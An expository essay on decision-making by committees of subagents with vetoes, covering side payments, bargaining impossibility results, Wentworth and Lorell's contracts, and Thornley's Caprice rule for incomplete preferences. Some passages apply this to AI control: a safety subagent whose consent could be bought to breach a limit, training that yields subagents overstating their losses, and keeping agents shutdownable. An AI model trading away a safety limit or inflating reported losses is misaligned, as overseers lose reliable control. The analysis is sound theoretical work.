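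Under majority rule, votes are a riskier form of side payment. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* describes the long-standing hope that a market would let voters who care more buy influence and compensate the others, and the objection that two voters who trade can harm a third. Casella and Turban (2014) analysed such a market in which everyone knows that a majority favours one of two alternatives. In equilibrium, only the most intense voter on each side buys votes, and each tries to buy enough to control the outcome alone. The minority wins more often than is efficient, and in a large electorate it wins about half the time, however small it is. Under unanimity, a member whom a trade would harm can block it or demand compensation.

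### Moral theories that own property

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd works out a detailed internal market for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. He models each theory as an economic agent that owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it (how likely the person thinks it is to be true). The theories can spend their shares, trade them and make contracts. On this approach, the right thing for the person to do is whatever the theories would do between them.

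In Lloyd's simplest case, a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations. The donor divides the money in proportion to these credences, so 60% goes to global health and 40% to future generations. If the donor instead maximized a weighted sum of the theories' values, all the money would go to global health, even if each cause were five times as good as the other according to the theory that favours it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant report in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like the proportional method.

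Theories can trade when they care about different resources. Lloyd imagines Kathleen, who has to choose both a career and where to donate. One of her theories holds that the world most needs her work on climate research, and the other that it most needs her donations to global health. The climate theory can buy some of the health theory's working hours with its own money, including the wages from the research. Kathleen then spends more of her time on climate research and gives all her money to global health. Both theories prefer this to each using its own share of hours and money.

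In another case, two theories own 50 units each and can buy three goods, which they value as follows.

| Good | Value per unit to theory 1 | Value per unit to theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −10 |
| Y | 9 | 9 |
| Z | −10 | 10 |

If two theories each buy their favourite good, they get 50 units of X and 50 of Z, which is worth 0 to both. If they instead sign a contract to spend everything on Y, the result is worth 900 to each. Lloyd also lets theories trade a say in one decision for a say in a later one, which in his example raises the value to each from 750 to 1,100.

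With vetoes, the theories would have reached the 900 without a contract. If unspent units are worth nothing and the default is to spend nothing, theory 1 vetoes Z, theory 2 vetoes X, and both accept Y. Owners can harm each other without consent, so they need an agreement to prevent harm that a veto would block. For the donor, however, ownership determines how the money is split, which vetoes would leave open. Both theories think a donation to either charity is better than none, so neither would veto any split.

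Some choices can't be divided, such as whether to kill one person to save five. For these, Lloyd gives each theory a share of lottery tickets equal to its credence, and the theory that wins the draw decides. Before the draw, the theories can trade tickets or agree on an action to take whichever one wins.

One feature of Lloyd's contracts would cause trouble in a committee of subagents. Suppose two theories own equal shares of 100 units now and have a 20% chance of receiving another 100 later. Theory 1 strongly dislikes what theory 2 would do with the later units, so it lets theory 2 spend all of the first 100 in return for a promise that about 75 of any later units will go to the good theory 1 prefers. This deal raises the expected value from 0 to about 36 for theory 1 and from 100 to about 115 for theory 2.

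If the extra units do arrive, Lloyd recalculates the bargain as if their arrival had been known from the start, and Theory 1's good then gets only 55 units. He also recalculates when the person's credences change, because he thinks a person should not be governed by "the dead hand" of past evidence and beliefs. This is a reasonable view of moral uncertainty, but a subagent that had given something up in exchange for the promise would receive less than it was promised and would have little reason to accept such promises again. A committee that relies on side payments has to make them immediately or enforce the promises as originally agreed.

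### When members have no common currency

Lloyd denies that units of value can be compared across moral theories, and trade doesn't require such comparisons. Each theory only has to rank what it receives above what it gives up. Multiplying all of a theory's values by 100 leaves these rankings unchanged, so the trades stay the same. Side payments therefore require less than the Kaldor–Hicks test does when it adds up totals. They require a resource that both members want, but a unit of it doesn't have to be worth the same to each.

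If members' votes are weighted by what they stand to lose or gain, any threshold below unanimity requires a common scale for those stakes. Farzulla (2026) analyses a rule of this kind in *The Axiom of Consent* and points out that someone must first put the stakes on such a scale. Under full unanimity the weights don't matter, because every member with any stake has to consent.

The currency still has to be valuable enough to the member that receives it. Suppose that P lowers B's utility by 2 units, and that each hour of computing time is worth 1 to A but only ½ to B. B needs at least 4 hours to accept P, and A will offer as many as 6, so they can agree. If an hour is worth only ¼ to B, B needs 8 hours and P remains blocked. They can agree only if an hour is worth at least ⅓ to B.

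A safety member that cares only about whether the agent stays within a limit won't accept computing time in exchange for its agreement. The other members can get its agreement only by offering another action that it wants for its own sake, and there may not be one. Giving it a use for computing time would make trade possible, but the others could then use computing time to get its agreement to a breach of the limit.

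### Hidden gains and losses

So far, A and B have each known what P is worth to the other. If each knows only its own figure, B will tend to exaggerate its loss and A to understate its gain, and they may fail to reach a deal that would have benefited both. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem. Their proof concerns a seller and a buyer of a single object, but the mathematics is the same when B sells its agreement to A.

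Their theorem concerns four conditions that one would want a procedure to meet:

- The agent takes the action whenever A's gain exceeds B's loss, and not otherwise.
- Neither member can expect to gain by misreporting its figure.
- Each member, knowing its own figure, expects to do at least as well as under the default.
- Nobody outside the committee has to contribute money.

The theorem assumes that the two figures are independent, that every value in each member's range is possible, and that the members are risk neutral. If the two ranges also overlap, no procedure meets all four conditions. The result covers haggling as well as formal reports, because a broker could replace any form of haggling by asking both members for their true figures and then playing their strategies for them, which economists call the revelation principle.

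In the standard case, A's gain and B's loss are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. To ensure honesty, the agent could ask both members for their figures and act if the gain is larger, charging A the amount of B's loss and paying B the amount of A's gain. Neither member's report would then affect its own price, so neither would have a reason to lie. But if A's gain is 0.7 and B's loss is 0.4, A pays 0.4 and B receives 0.7, so someone else must supply the remaining 0.3. The shortfall always equals the surplus from the action, which averages 1/6 over all possible pairs of figures. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no efficient and voluntary procedure can work with a smaller average subsidy.

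Without a subsidy, the best procedure takes the action only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least 1/4. The average surplus is then 9/64, about 84% of the maximum of 1/6. The agent passes up 7/16 of the worthwhile actions, those with the smallest surplus.

Chatterjee and Samuelson give a simple way to achieve this. A and B simultaneously name a price, and if A's is higher, the agent takes the action and A pays B the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, B asks for 1/4 plus two thirds of its loss, and A offers 1/12 plus two thirds of its gain. If A would gain 0.6 and B would lose 0.4, A offers about 0.48 and B asks for about 0.52. They fail to agree, although a price of 0.5 would have left both better off. B asks for 0.25 even when it would lose nothing. Still, no other strategies or rules would produce a larger average surplus in this case without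 a subsidy.

The result doesn't apply if the members already know that the gain exceeds the loss. If everyone knows that A gains at least 5 from P and that B loses at most 3, both will accept a fixed price of 4. A fixed price can also work when only a few values are possible. Suppose B loses either 1 or 4 and A gains either 0 or 3. At a price of 2, both agree to P exactly when A's gain exceeds B's loss.

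Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the impossibility also depends on how the parties value money. They find that efficient trade is possible if the parties are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. Subagents that value every hour of computing time equally meet neither condition, so the original theorem applies to them.

### Many members with vetoes

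A larger committee can also have trouble collecting the payment. C gains 1 from P and pays nothing. If P were worth only 1.5 to A, A couldn't cover B's loss of 2 alone, and C would have to contribute at least 0.5. But C would have an incentive to pretend not to care about P, in the hope that A would find the money elsewhere.

In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's agreement when each member privately knows what a yes is worth to it. They proved that, if the members' values are independent and some very mild conditions hold, the probability of an efficient yes falls to zero as the number of members increases. They also gave an example in which this happens even though everyone knows a yes would be efficient.

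Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain why group size matters. The only thing that discourages a member from exaggerating is the risk of preventing a change it would have profited from. In a large group, one member's report hardly affects the decision, so that risk almost disappears.

Suppose an action would give A 0.75 units for each of the other members, and each of those members has an even chance of losing 1 unit or nothing. With 100 other members, A gains 75 and the others lose about 50 in total, so the action is almost certainly worthwhile. But any member can claim a loss. To deter false claims, A has to pay members that admit to no loss almost as much as it pays those that really lose, so its payments approach 100, more than it gains. The only remedy is to act only when unusually few members claim a loss, which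 makes claiming one less profitable. The last column below gives the highest probability that any voluntary procedure can achieve without a subsidy.

| Other members | Action is worthwhile | Action goes ahead, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 20 | 98% | 31% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 10% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 1.5% |

Side payments therefore do little for the very large committees that some people have proposed for controlling an AI in detail, unless the members know one another's losses. In a committee of two or three members, side payments can recover most of what the vetoes block.

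Lehrer and Neeman give American oil fields as a real example. When several owners pump from one field, they waste less oil if they run it as a single unit, and nearly everyone in the industry agreed on this. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery, owners had not fully unified operations in as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas.

Economists have found a way around these results when members' information is correlated, so that one member's report helps to check another's. Their work shows that even a slight correlation can let a designer carry out almost any decision rule, by betting with each member on what the others will report. Lehrer and Neeman acknowledge this work but doubt that the method would succeed in a large group, because the designer would have to know what each member believes about each of the others. They extend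 the impossibility to cases where members know a lot about their neighbours and little about the group, provided the procedure treats everyone anonymously. Someone who built all the subagents might know enough to do without anonymity, so betting is more promising for an AI than for a population of oil companies.

Holding out is a separate problem that can arise even if the members know each other's losses. Suppose A gains 6 from an action and three other members lose 1 each. Once two of them have accepted a payment of 1, A has 4 left, and the last member can ask for nearly all of it, so each of the three would rather be last. A could make a joint offer that lapses unless all three accept, but each could still reject it in the hope of a better one. Buchanan and Tullock's cost of reaching agreement includes the delay caused by holding out.

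### Reading the valuations

The designer of an AI might avoid the problem of private information by inspecting the subagents' code. A person can hide how much a piece of land is worth to them, but a subagent's utility function may be a few lines that anyone can read. Lehrer and Neeman partly support this reply, noting that if everyone's utilities are common knowledge, it isn't difficult to find transfers that benefit every member whenever such transfers exist.

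The reply succeeds when the utility functions are hand-written and the outcomes are well understood. The agent can calculate that B would lose 2 from P, so B gains nothing by claiming to lose 5. But if the agent can calculate everyone's loss, it hardly needs to ask for consent, because it could set the correct compensation itself, as under a liability rule. A veto would then serve mainly to give B a share of the surplus and to protect B if the calculation was wrong.

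The reply is weaker for subagents that have learned their goals through training, because their utility functions aren't written down. Even a readable utility function doesn't show how much a member would expect to lose from a particular action, since that also depends on what the member thinks will happen. A safety member that has run its own tests may know of a danger that the designer doesn't, in which case the designer could know its goals without knowing its expected loss.

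If payments depend on what the designer reads when inspecting the members, and training favours members that collect larger payments, training may gradually produce members whose losses look larger than they are. This depends on the training method, but a designer who trains the members after introducing payments can't assume that the readings will stay accurate.

Approximate readings can still help. Suppose the designer reads A's gain from P as 6 and B's loss as 2, and each reading may be off by up to 2. A's gain is then at least 4 and B's loss is at most 4, so both will accept a price of 4 whatever the true figures are. More generally, a fixed price works whenever the difference between the readings is at least as large as the two possible errors combined. The members have to bargain only over closer cases, where less is at stake.

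Small errors matter more in large committees, because A has to pay every member enough to cover the largest loss consistent with its reading. With 100 members and errors of up to 0.1 in either direction, this margin can add as much as 20 units to the total payment.

### Promises that undermine each other

Even with complete information, members may not choose payments that lead to an efficient result. In a 2005 paper in *The Review of Economic Studies*, Jackson and Wilkie let players make binding promises, before a game, to pay one another if certain actions occur. The players have complete information, and promises cost nothing to write or enforce.

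In their main example, two players decide whether to contribute to something that benefits both. Contributing costs a player 5. One contribution is worth 4 to each player, and a second is worth another 3 to each. If both contribute, each ends up with 2, for a total of 4. But whatever the other does, each player does better by not contributing, so without promises neither contributes and both get 0.

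If each player promises to pay the other a sum of 2 for contributing, both will contribute. But player 1 can do better by replacing its promise with an offer to pay player 2 slightly more than 1 for every contribution, whoever makes it. The table gives the payoffs to players 1 and 2 when that offer is 1.1 and player 2's promise still stands.

| Who contributes | No promises | Both promise 2 | Player 1 switches to the new offer |
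|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (1.8, 2.2) |
| Only player 1 | (−1, 4) | (1, 2) | (−0.1, 3.1) |
| Only player 2 | (4, −1) | (2, 1) | (2.9, 0.1) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Under the new offer, player 1 prefers not to contribute, whatever player 2 does, because it would have to pay for its own contribution too. Player 2 then prefers to contribute, since 0.1 is better than 0. Player 1 gets 2.9 instead of 2, but the total falls from 4 to 3. Player 2 could do the same, so each can secure almost 3 by choosing its promises well. No outcome gives both of them that much, so no set of promises that leads both to contribute is stable.

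Jackson and Wilkie find that promises can still support an efficient outcome when only one side causes harm, as with the mill and the laundry. A's payment to B for accepting P resembles that case, because only A is trying to buy a change and B can refuse. Jackson and Wilkie's negative result is more relevant to committees whose members each control their own resources, as Lloyd's moral theories do, and can try to influence how the others use theirs. A later paper, *Alternate contracts for side payments*, finds that letting two players take turns making offers preserves more efficient outcomes of a certain kind than having them make promises simultaneously.

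A third player makes efficient play much easier to support. In a two-player game, if player 1 promises to pay player 2 a large penalty for failing to contribute, player 2 can cancel the promise by offering to refund the penalty. If player 1 promises the same penalty to each of two others, either of them would have to refund twice what it received to cancel the promise, which isn't worthwhile, so player 1 can commit itself. A committee of two could get the same benefit by adding a member with no stake in the decision to hold deposits that the others forfeit if they break their promises.

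With three or more players, however, every equilibrium of the original game also remains possible, including the inefficient ones, so the members may still settle on a bad outcome. Jackson and Wilkie warn that if all the players but one can act together, they can refund the remaining player's penalties, which brings back the difficulties of the two-player game.

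## Contracts that trade vetoes across decisions

Members can also compensate each other by giving up vetoes. B vetoes action P, which gives the three members payoffs of (6, −2, 1), and A vetoes action Q, which gives them (−3, 5, 1). If the committee votes on the two as a single proposal, the combined payoffs are (3, 3, 2) and nobody objects. A and B don't need to transfer computing time or money to each other, because each gains more from one action than it loses from the other.

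This is harder when the decisions come up at different times. If P comes up today and Q next week, A will want to veto Q once the agent has taken P, since vetoing Q leaves A with 6 instead of 3. B can foresee this, so it vetoes P and both end up with nothing. They need a binding contract in which A gives up its veto over Q in return for B giving up its veto over P. A designer could enforce it by making the voting procedure ignore any veto that a member has signed away.

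The members may also be unsure which actions will come up. Over a long series of decisions, the Kaldor–Hicks test approves every P and every Q, even if one is so common that A or B loses overall. Under a contract, a member that expects to lose can refuse to sign.

### The pizza argument

In 2019, Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* presented a committee with vetoes as a sensible way for an agent to have incomplete preferences. Wentworth thought that such an agent need not follow a dominated strategy, one that another available strategy beats by every member's standard. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute convinced him otherwise, arguing that the subagents would make contracts with one another that filled in the missing preferences until the group acted on a single utility function.

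Wentworth and Lorell (2023) worked out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* after the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that people can switch off. In their example, two friends, David and John, share a pizza and value the possible toppings as follows.

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
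| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Someone occasionally offers to replace John and David's pizza with another, and either of them can veto the swap. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, which would take him from 2 to 1. David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, which would take him from 3 to 2. But the two swaps together would replace mushroom with pepperoni, which both prefer.

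Before any offers arrive, John and David sign a contract. John gives up his veto over swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto over swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now ranks every pizza, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, and a single utility function can represent that ranking.

The contract's value is easy to calculate from the utilities Wentworth and Lorell give, though they don't do this themselves. Suppose the pair will receive just one offer, and they are equally likely to be holding a mushroom pizza when someone offers anchovy or an anchovy pizza when someone offers pepperoni. The table gives the pair's average utilities.

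| Who gives up a veto | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2 |
| Only John | 3 | 1 |
| Only David | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The contract raises both averages by 0.5, even though either person would lose by being the only one to give up a veto. It doesn't protect them in every case. If they start with mushroom, John ends up with anchovy, which his veto would have prevented. He accepts this risk because he is equally likely to benefit from a swap to pepperoni.

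### Giving up a veto only some of the time

The contract doesn't always work in this form. If the pair starts with anchovy 80% of the time, David will often have to accept pepperoni and will rarely get anchovy in return. His average falls from 2.6 to 2.2, while John's rises from 1.2 to 2.6, so David won't sign.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw, made when the two sign, that determines which vetoes they lose. Suppose John always loses his veto, but David has only a one in four chance of losing his. David's average is then 2.8 and John's is 1.4, so both gain 0.2.

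The probability of one in four keeps the total chance of ending up with anchovy at 80%, the same as without a contract. The other 20% of the time, the pair now gets pepperoni instead of mushroom. David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain, no matter how strongly they feel about anchovy. The contract therefore doesn't require a common currency, or even numerical utilities. The members only need to know how each of them ranks the options and how often each offer is likely to come up.

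Wentworth and Lorell's general method works the same way. They first suppose that both members give up their vetoes, and check whether anchovy becomes more or less common. If it becomes less common, they lower David's chance of losing his veto until anchovy is as common as before, and if it becomes more common, they lower John's. Anchovy's frequency changes smoothly with these chances, so some value in between must restore the original frequency.

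In their own version of the example, the pair receives three random pizza offers in a row. Suppose the pair starts with cheese, and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four pizzas. To keep anchovy as common as before, David should lose his veto two-thirds of the time, and John should always lose his.

| | Both keep their vetoes | Both give them up | David gives his up two times in three |
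|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with mushroom | 6.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Ends with pepperoni | 21.9% | 29.7% | 26.6% |
| Ends with anchovy | 14.1% | 10.9% | 14.1% |
| Ends with sausage | 57.8% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| David's average | 3.23 | 3.25 | 3.28 |
| John's average | 3.23 | 3.34 | 3.28 |

The contract raises each average by only about 0.05 here, because the pair often ends up with sausage without it. The gains are larger when fewer offers suit everyone.

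The same method helps A and B. If one decision in five is a Q and the agent approves everything, B loses 0.6 per decision on average. Suppose instead that A gives up its veto over every Q, and B gives up its veto over half of the Ps. A then averages 1.8 per decision, B averages 0.2 and C averages 0.6. The agent passes up many Ps that would have raised the total, but B no longer loses on average.

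There is usually more than one contract that both members would accept. When the pair starts with anchovy 80% of the time, David and John both gain if David's chance of losing his veto is between one in eight and one in two. David prefers a lower chance and John a higher one, so they still have to bargain over which contract to sign.

### Why the missing preferences disappear

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either. David and John's preferences are strongly incomplete because, as a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either.

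The simpler pizza example in Wentworth's earlier essay doesn't meet this definition. That agent can't rank pepperoni against mushroom, but it ranks every other pair of its four pizzas, so one could give pepperoni and mushroom the same utility. Adding a small sweetener makes its preferences strongly incomplete, because the agent prefers pepperoni with a penny to pepperoni alone but won't exchange mushroom for either.

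If preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function can represent them. If an agent can't rank two options but prefers a third to one of them, it must also prefer the third to the other, since otherwise its preferences would be strongly incomplete or inconsistent. Options that the agent can't rank against each other therefore form groups, which it ranks from worst to best, and everything in a group can have the same utility. The agent may still refuse to swap options within a group. An ordinary utility maximizer with small trading costs would make the swap for a tiny payment, and Wentworth and Lorell treat the two agents as equivalent.

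If preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract will make every member better off on average. Members who can sign any contract they like will therefore keep signing until no strong incompleteness remains. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that, unless bargaining breaks down, only preferences equivalent to a single utility function are stable.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to financial markets, which were Wentworth's original example of a committee. Most economists think that no single utility function describes a typical real market. In Wentworth and Lorell's view, either the economists are wrong or traders are passing up deals that would benefit all of them, in which case someone could earn a fee by arranging those deals.

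The contracts may also not be worth making. A participant in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* made this point, and added that, under the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, private information can prevent worthwhile deals. Private information is less of an obstacle here than for side payments, because a contract that leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged benefits both members however strong their feelings are. But the members can still mislead each other about their rankings, or about which offers they expect.

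### What the members have to agree on

Wentworth and Lorell point out that their argument assumes the members have the same beliefs about future offers. Suppose David thinks the pair will start with anchovy 90% of the time, but John thinks the two starts are equally likely. David will then agree to give up his veto at most two ninths as often as John gives up his, but John will insist that David do so at least half as often, so no contract satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help, because people with different beliefs can find bets that both expect to win. But David and John would need something to bet with, so they would again need a currency.

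The members' values can also change. In the basic example, an offer replaces whatever pizza the pair has. If offers are instead for particular swaps, David and John may want a mushroom pizza because they expect to meet vegetarians who will trade sausage for it. Mushroom becomes less valuable as time runs out, or if they learn that few vegetarians are coming. A contract based on its original value could soon become a bad deal, so Wentworth and Lorell think the members should commit to a policy that accounts for new information rather than to a fixed ranking.

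Both vetoes must also have some chance of mattering. One participant in the discussion imagined two people on a desert island waiting for a boat that can save only one of them. Neither will agree to let the other be saved, because whoever stays behind will die and can't benefit from later concessions. This is consistent in principle with the original argument, since a swap that can never happen adds nothing to a contract. But contracts will be of little use where the losses are permanent.

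Another participant objected that random contracts still miss some sure gains. Suppose offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni are three times as common as offers to swap mushroom for anchovy, so John always gives up his veto and David gives up his a third of the time. If the pair starts with mushroom and receives one offer of each kind, it reaches pepperoni only a third of the time. Otherwise it stops at anchovy, and John is worse off than when he started. The contract therefore isn't the best one imaginable, but the argument only requires it to be better than no contract. If a better one exists, the members have even more reason to give up their vetoes.

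### Comparing whole sequences of trades

Thornley accepts that a committee with vetoes can end up with a worse result than necessary. In his reply to Wentworth and Lorell, he argues that this is caused by the way the committee decides rather than by its incomplete preferences. The veto rule is short-sighted because each member compares the next pizza with the current one and ignores what might come later.

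He proposes a different rule, which he calls Caprice after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Under this rule, the agent never makes a sequence of trades if another available sequence would lead to an outcome that all its utility functions rank at least as high and at least one ranks higher. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

Suppose the pair has a mushroom pizza and knows that it can swap the mushroom for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni. Caprice rules out keeping the mushroom, because pepperoni is better for both David and John. It allows the pair to stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni. The pair therefore avoids the dominated result without ranking anchovy against pepperoni.

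The agent also has to remember what it has turned down. If it chose freely whenever it had no preference, it could swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, which both members like less than pepperoni. Vetoes prevent this by blocking both swaps. An agent that follows Caprice may make the first swap but not the second.

As a rule for a committee, Caprice protects the members less than a contract does. When the two starts are equally likely, it rules out keeping both vetoes but allows the other three arrangements. In one of these, John alone gives up his veto, which he would never agree to in a contract because it lowers his average from 1.5 to 1.

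The committee could keep more of its protection by voting on whole sequences. Both members would approve going from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, and John would veto stopping at anchovy. But once they had the anchovy pizza, David would want to keep it. The plan works only if he can't then veto the trade for pepperoni, just as A must be unable to veto Q after the agent has taken P. So even a far-sighted committee needs something like a contract if its members can go back on a plan.

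Wentworth replied that an agent rarely knows in advance which trades will be available. When someone offers David and John anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they don't know whether anyone will offer pepperoni later. Thornley answered that the agent can compare gambles the same way it compares pizzas.

In the pizza example, let c be the chance that an offer of pepperoni follows. If the pair accepts anchovy and then takes pepperoni whenever it can, David gets 3 − c on average and John gets 1 + 2c. Keeping the mushroom pizza gives David 1 and John 2. If c is more than one half, accepting is better for both, so Caprice requires it. If c is less than one half, accepting leaves John worse off on average, and Caprice allows the agent to accept or refuse.

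No contract would help when c is less than one half either, because John would lose on average no matter how often David gave up his veto. Wentworth and Lorell's argument works only if there is some chance that the pair will already have anchovy when an offer of pepperoni arrives, so that David has enough to give John in return. Uncertainty about future offers therefore limits both contracts and Caprice.

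If the agent refuses and an offer of pepperoni then comes up, it has missed an improvement. One participant thought this should count as a dominated strategy. On this stricter standard, one gamble beats another if it turns out better in at least one case and never turns out worse, even if the agent can't rank the results in the other cases. Thornley showed that the standard leads to a cycle. Suppose someone can't rank a career as an accountant against one as a musician, and small changes in pay make no difference to this. The standard then requires the following preferences:

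- a musician's career over a coin toss between being a worse-paid musician and a better-paid accountant
- that coin toss over an accountant's career
- an accountant's career over a coin toss between being a worse-paid accountant and a better-paid musician
- that second coin toss over a musician's career

A person who followed the standard would therefore have inconsistent preferences, which are worse than incomplete ones. This is a good reason to judge a choice by what the agent could expect at the time, as Thornley does.

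### Short-sighted agents and far-sighted designers

Thornley's reply doesn't cover the short-sighted agent, which can't use Caprice because it doesn't think about later trades. But such an agent doesn't know what it has missed. If it keeps its mushroom pizza and never learns that a trade for pepperoni was coming, the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell noticed the oddity that their subagents ignore the future when they trade but think about it carefully when they sign contracts. They suggest this makes sense if the planning happens elsewhere, for example if a designer, evolution or a training process shapes the preferences of an agent that then acts short-sightedly. They also suggest that the subagents could consider future trades throughout, which would remove the inconsistency but require contracts that change over time.

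Thornley grants that a far-sighted designer could improve a short-sighted agent's results by completing its preferences, but he adds that this depends on which opportunities are likely. Suppose an agent can't rank X against Y. Half the time, choosing Y first would let it get an improved version of X later, and the other half, choosing X first would let it get an improved version of Y. A short-sighted agent then misses an improvement half the time, however often it chooses X, so giving it a fixed preference between X and Y doesn't help.

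A designer may also have reasons to leave the preferences incomplete. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025, revised July 2026) proposes keeping agents shutdownable by training them to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Training that rewards results might fill in the missing preferences anyway, and Thornley acknowledged in 2023 that he hadn't yet worked out how serious this problem was.

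### Whether preferences fill in over time

Another objection to Caprice is that it might gradually complete the agent's preferences. Each time the agent chooses between two options that it can't rank, it has to avoid later options that it ranks below the one it turned down. After enough choices, it might behave just like an agent with a full ranking. Thornley replied that this would take a very wide range of choices and might never happen.

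*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which is similar to Caprice. The agent chooses any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan beat at an earlier point. The essay proves that an agent with consistent preferences can use this rule to avoid every sure loss and take every sure gain that it can foresee, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. The agent never has to choose an option it likes less than another available one.

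How complete the agent's preferences become depends on what it knows. If it can foresee all its possible choices, it picks a plan at the start and then follows it. The essay compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay.

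Unexpected options can have a lasting effect. Suppose David and John choose anchovy over pepperoni, and then someone unexpectedly offers them mushroom. They can't accept, because they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have already turned pepperoni down. They now behave as if they preferred anchovy to mushroom, although they had no such preference at the start.

But the essay proves that this process has a limit. One can often sort the options into classes so that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. For example, mushroom and pepperoni form one class and anchovy forms another. The agent can always choose arbitrarily among the best options from each class, so it never has to develop a preference between pepperoni and anchovy. The proof covers unexpected options but not cases that combine them with chance events, which the essay leaves for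 later work.

The argument about foreseen choices did not satisfy Wentworth. In his view, the agent completes its preferences when it picks a plan at the start, and it acts on them permanently. He cares about what the agent actually does, and other plans it might have picked don't change that. The reply in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* is that the agent could choose differently if it faced the same options again, which an agent with a strict preference wouldn't do.

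In a single run, the agent's behaviour will fit a complete ranking. Watching many runs, or offering the agent a small payment to change its plan at the start, can distinguish it from an agent that has such a ranking. Whether the difference matters depends on how the designer intends to use the agent.

The mathematics also doesn't show that an agent will want to keep its preferences incomplete. Thornley conceded that an agent with no preference between two options has little reason to object to acquiring one later, because it will then choose something it already found acceptable. He called this a serious limitation. A contract between subagents is a greater threat to incompleteness, because it gives them a positive reason to fill in the missing preference.

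One reader of *Why Subagents?* wondered whether this threat is real for an agent that merely behaves like a committee, since without actual subagents there is nobody to make the deal. A participant in the later discussion answered that a single agent could notice that its preferences split into several complete rankings and trade these off against one another to acquire more resources. The agent would need to understand its own preferences and be able to commit to the trade, whereas a committee built by a designer already has separate members with reasons to bargain.

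In February 2026, a reader commenting on Wentworth's original essay warned newcomers that Wentworth had since changed his mind. The reader described contracts more loosely than the 2023 post does, and suggested that members could accept uneven trades and make up for them later, with money or by giving way on another decision. Such an arrangement doesn't need a random draw. But if the members rely on their reputations to enforce it, a member that expects no further trades has little reason to provide the compensation it owes.

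### Trades that leave everyone worse off

Under majority rule, trading votes can leave everyone worse off than if nobody had traded, even though each trade benefits the two people who make it. The political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams described this in 1973 as the paradox of vote trading.

Suppose A, B and C decide by majority vote, and each pair has two motions to trade over. The table shows what A and B's two motions are worth to each member.

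| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion that A wants | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Motion that B wants | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Both pass | 1 | 1 | −4 |

Without a trade, both motions fail by two votes to one. If A and B agree to vote for each other's motions, both pass, A and B each gain 1, and C loses 4. Now suppose A and C have a similar pair of motions, and so do B and C. If all three pairs trade, each member gains 1 from each of its two trades and loses 4 from the trade between the other two, so all three end up with −2. A member that refuses to trade does worse, because it gives up its own gains and still loses 4 from the trade between the others.

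The unanimity rule prevents this, because C can veto both of A and B's motions. C can also veto P and Q. If C lost 4 units from Q instead of gaining 1, it would veto Q, and B would receive nothing for not vetoing P. So B would want C to sign the contract too.

When all the members must sign, each compares the whole contract with what it would get without one. If they judge the chances correctly, no contract they all sign can leave any of them worse off on average. In the example, all three would refuse a contract that passed the six motions but would sign one that banned the trades.

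A series of smaller contracts may be less safe. Suppose C sells A its veto over every action that uses a certain database. If A and B later make a deal about such actions, C can no longer block it, and the deal could leave C worse off than if it had kept its veto. The members can prevent this by requiring everyone to sign every contract, including members who have already given up their vetoes over the actions it covers.

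## Bargaining over a whole policy

When several contracts would benefit every member, the members still have to choose one, as David and John had to when they disagreed over how often David should lose his veto. A committee can make that choice using methods from bargaining theory, a branch of economics, and can use them to settle its whole policy at once.

### The Nash bargaining solution

A bargaining problem consists of the payoffs the members could reach together, including the average payoffs from lotteries, and a disagreement point, which is what each member receives if they fail to agree. In a committee with vetoes, the disagreement point is the payoff from the default action.

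The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), looked for a rule that picks one outcome from every such problem. The standard version of his argument puts four conditions on the rule:

- No other available outcome is a Pareto improvement on the chosen one.
- If the members' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Changing the units or the zero point of a member's utility function makes no difference.
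- Removing options that the members would not have chosen makes no difference.

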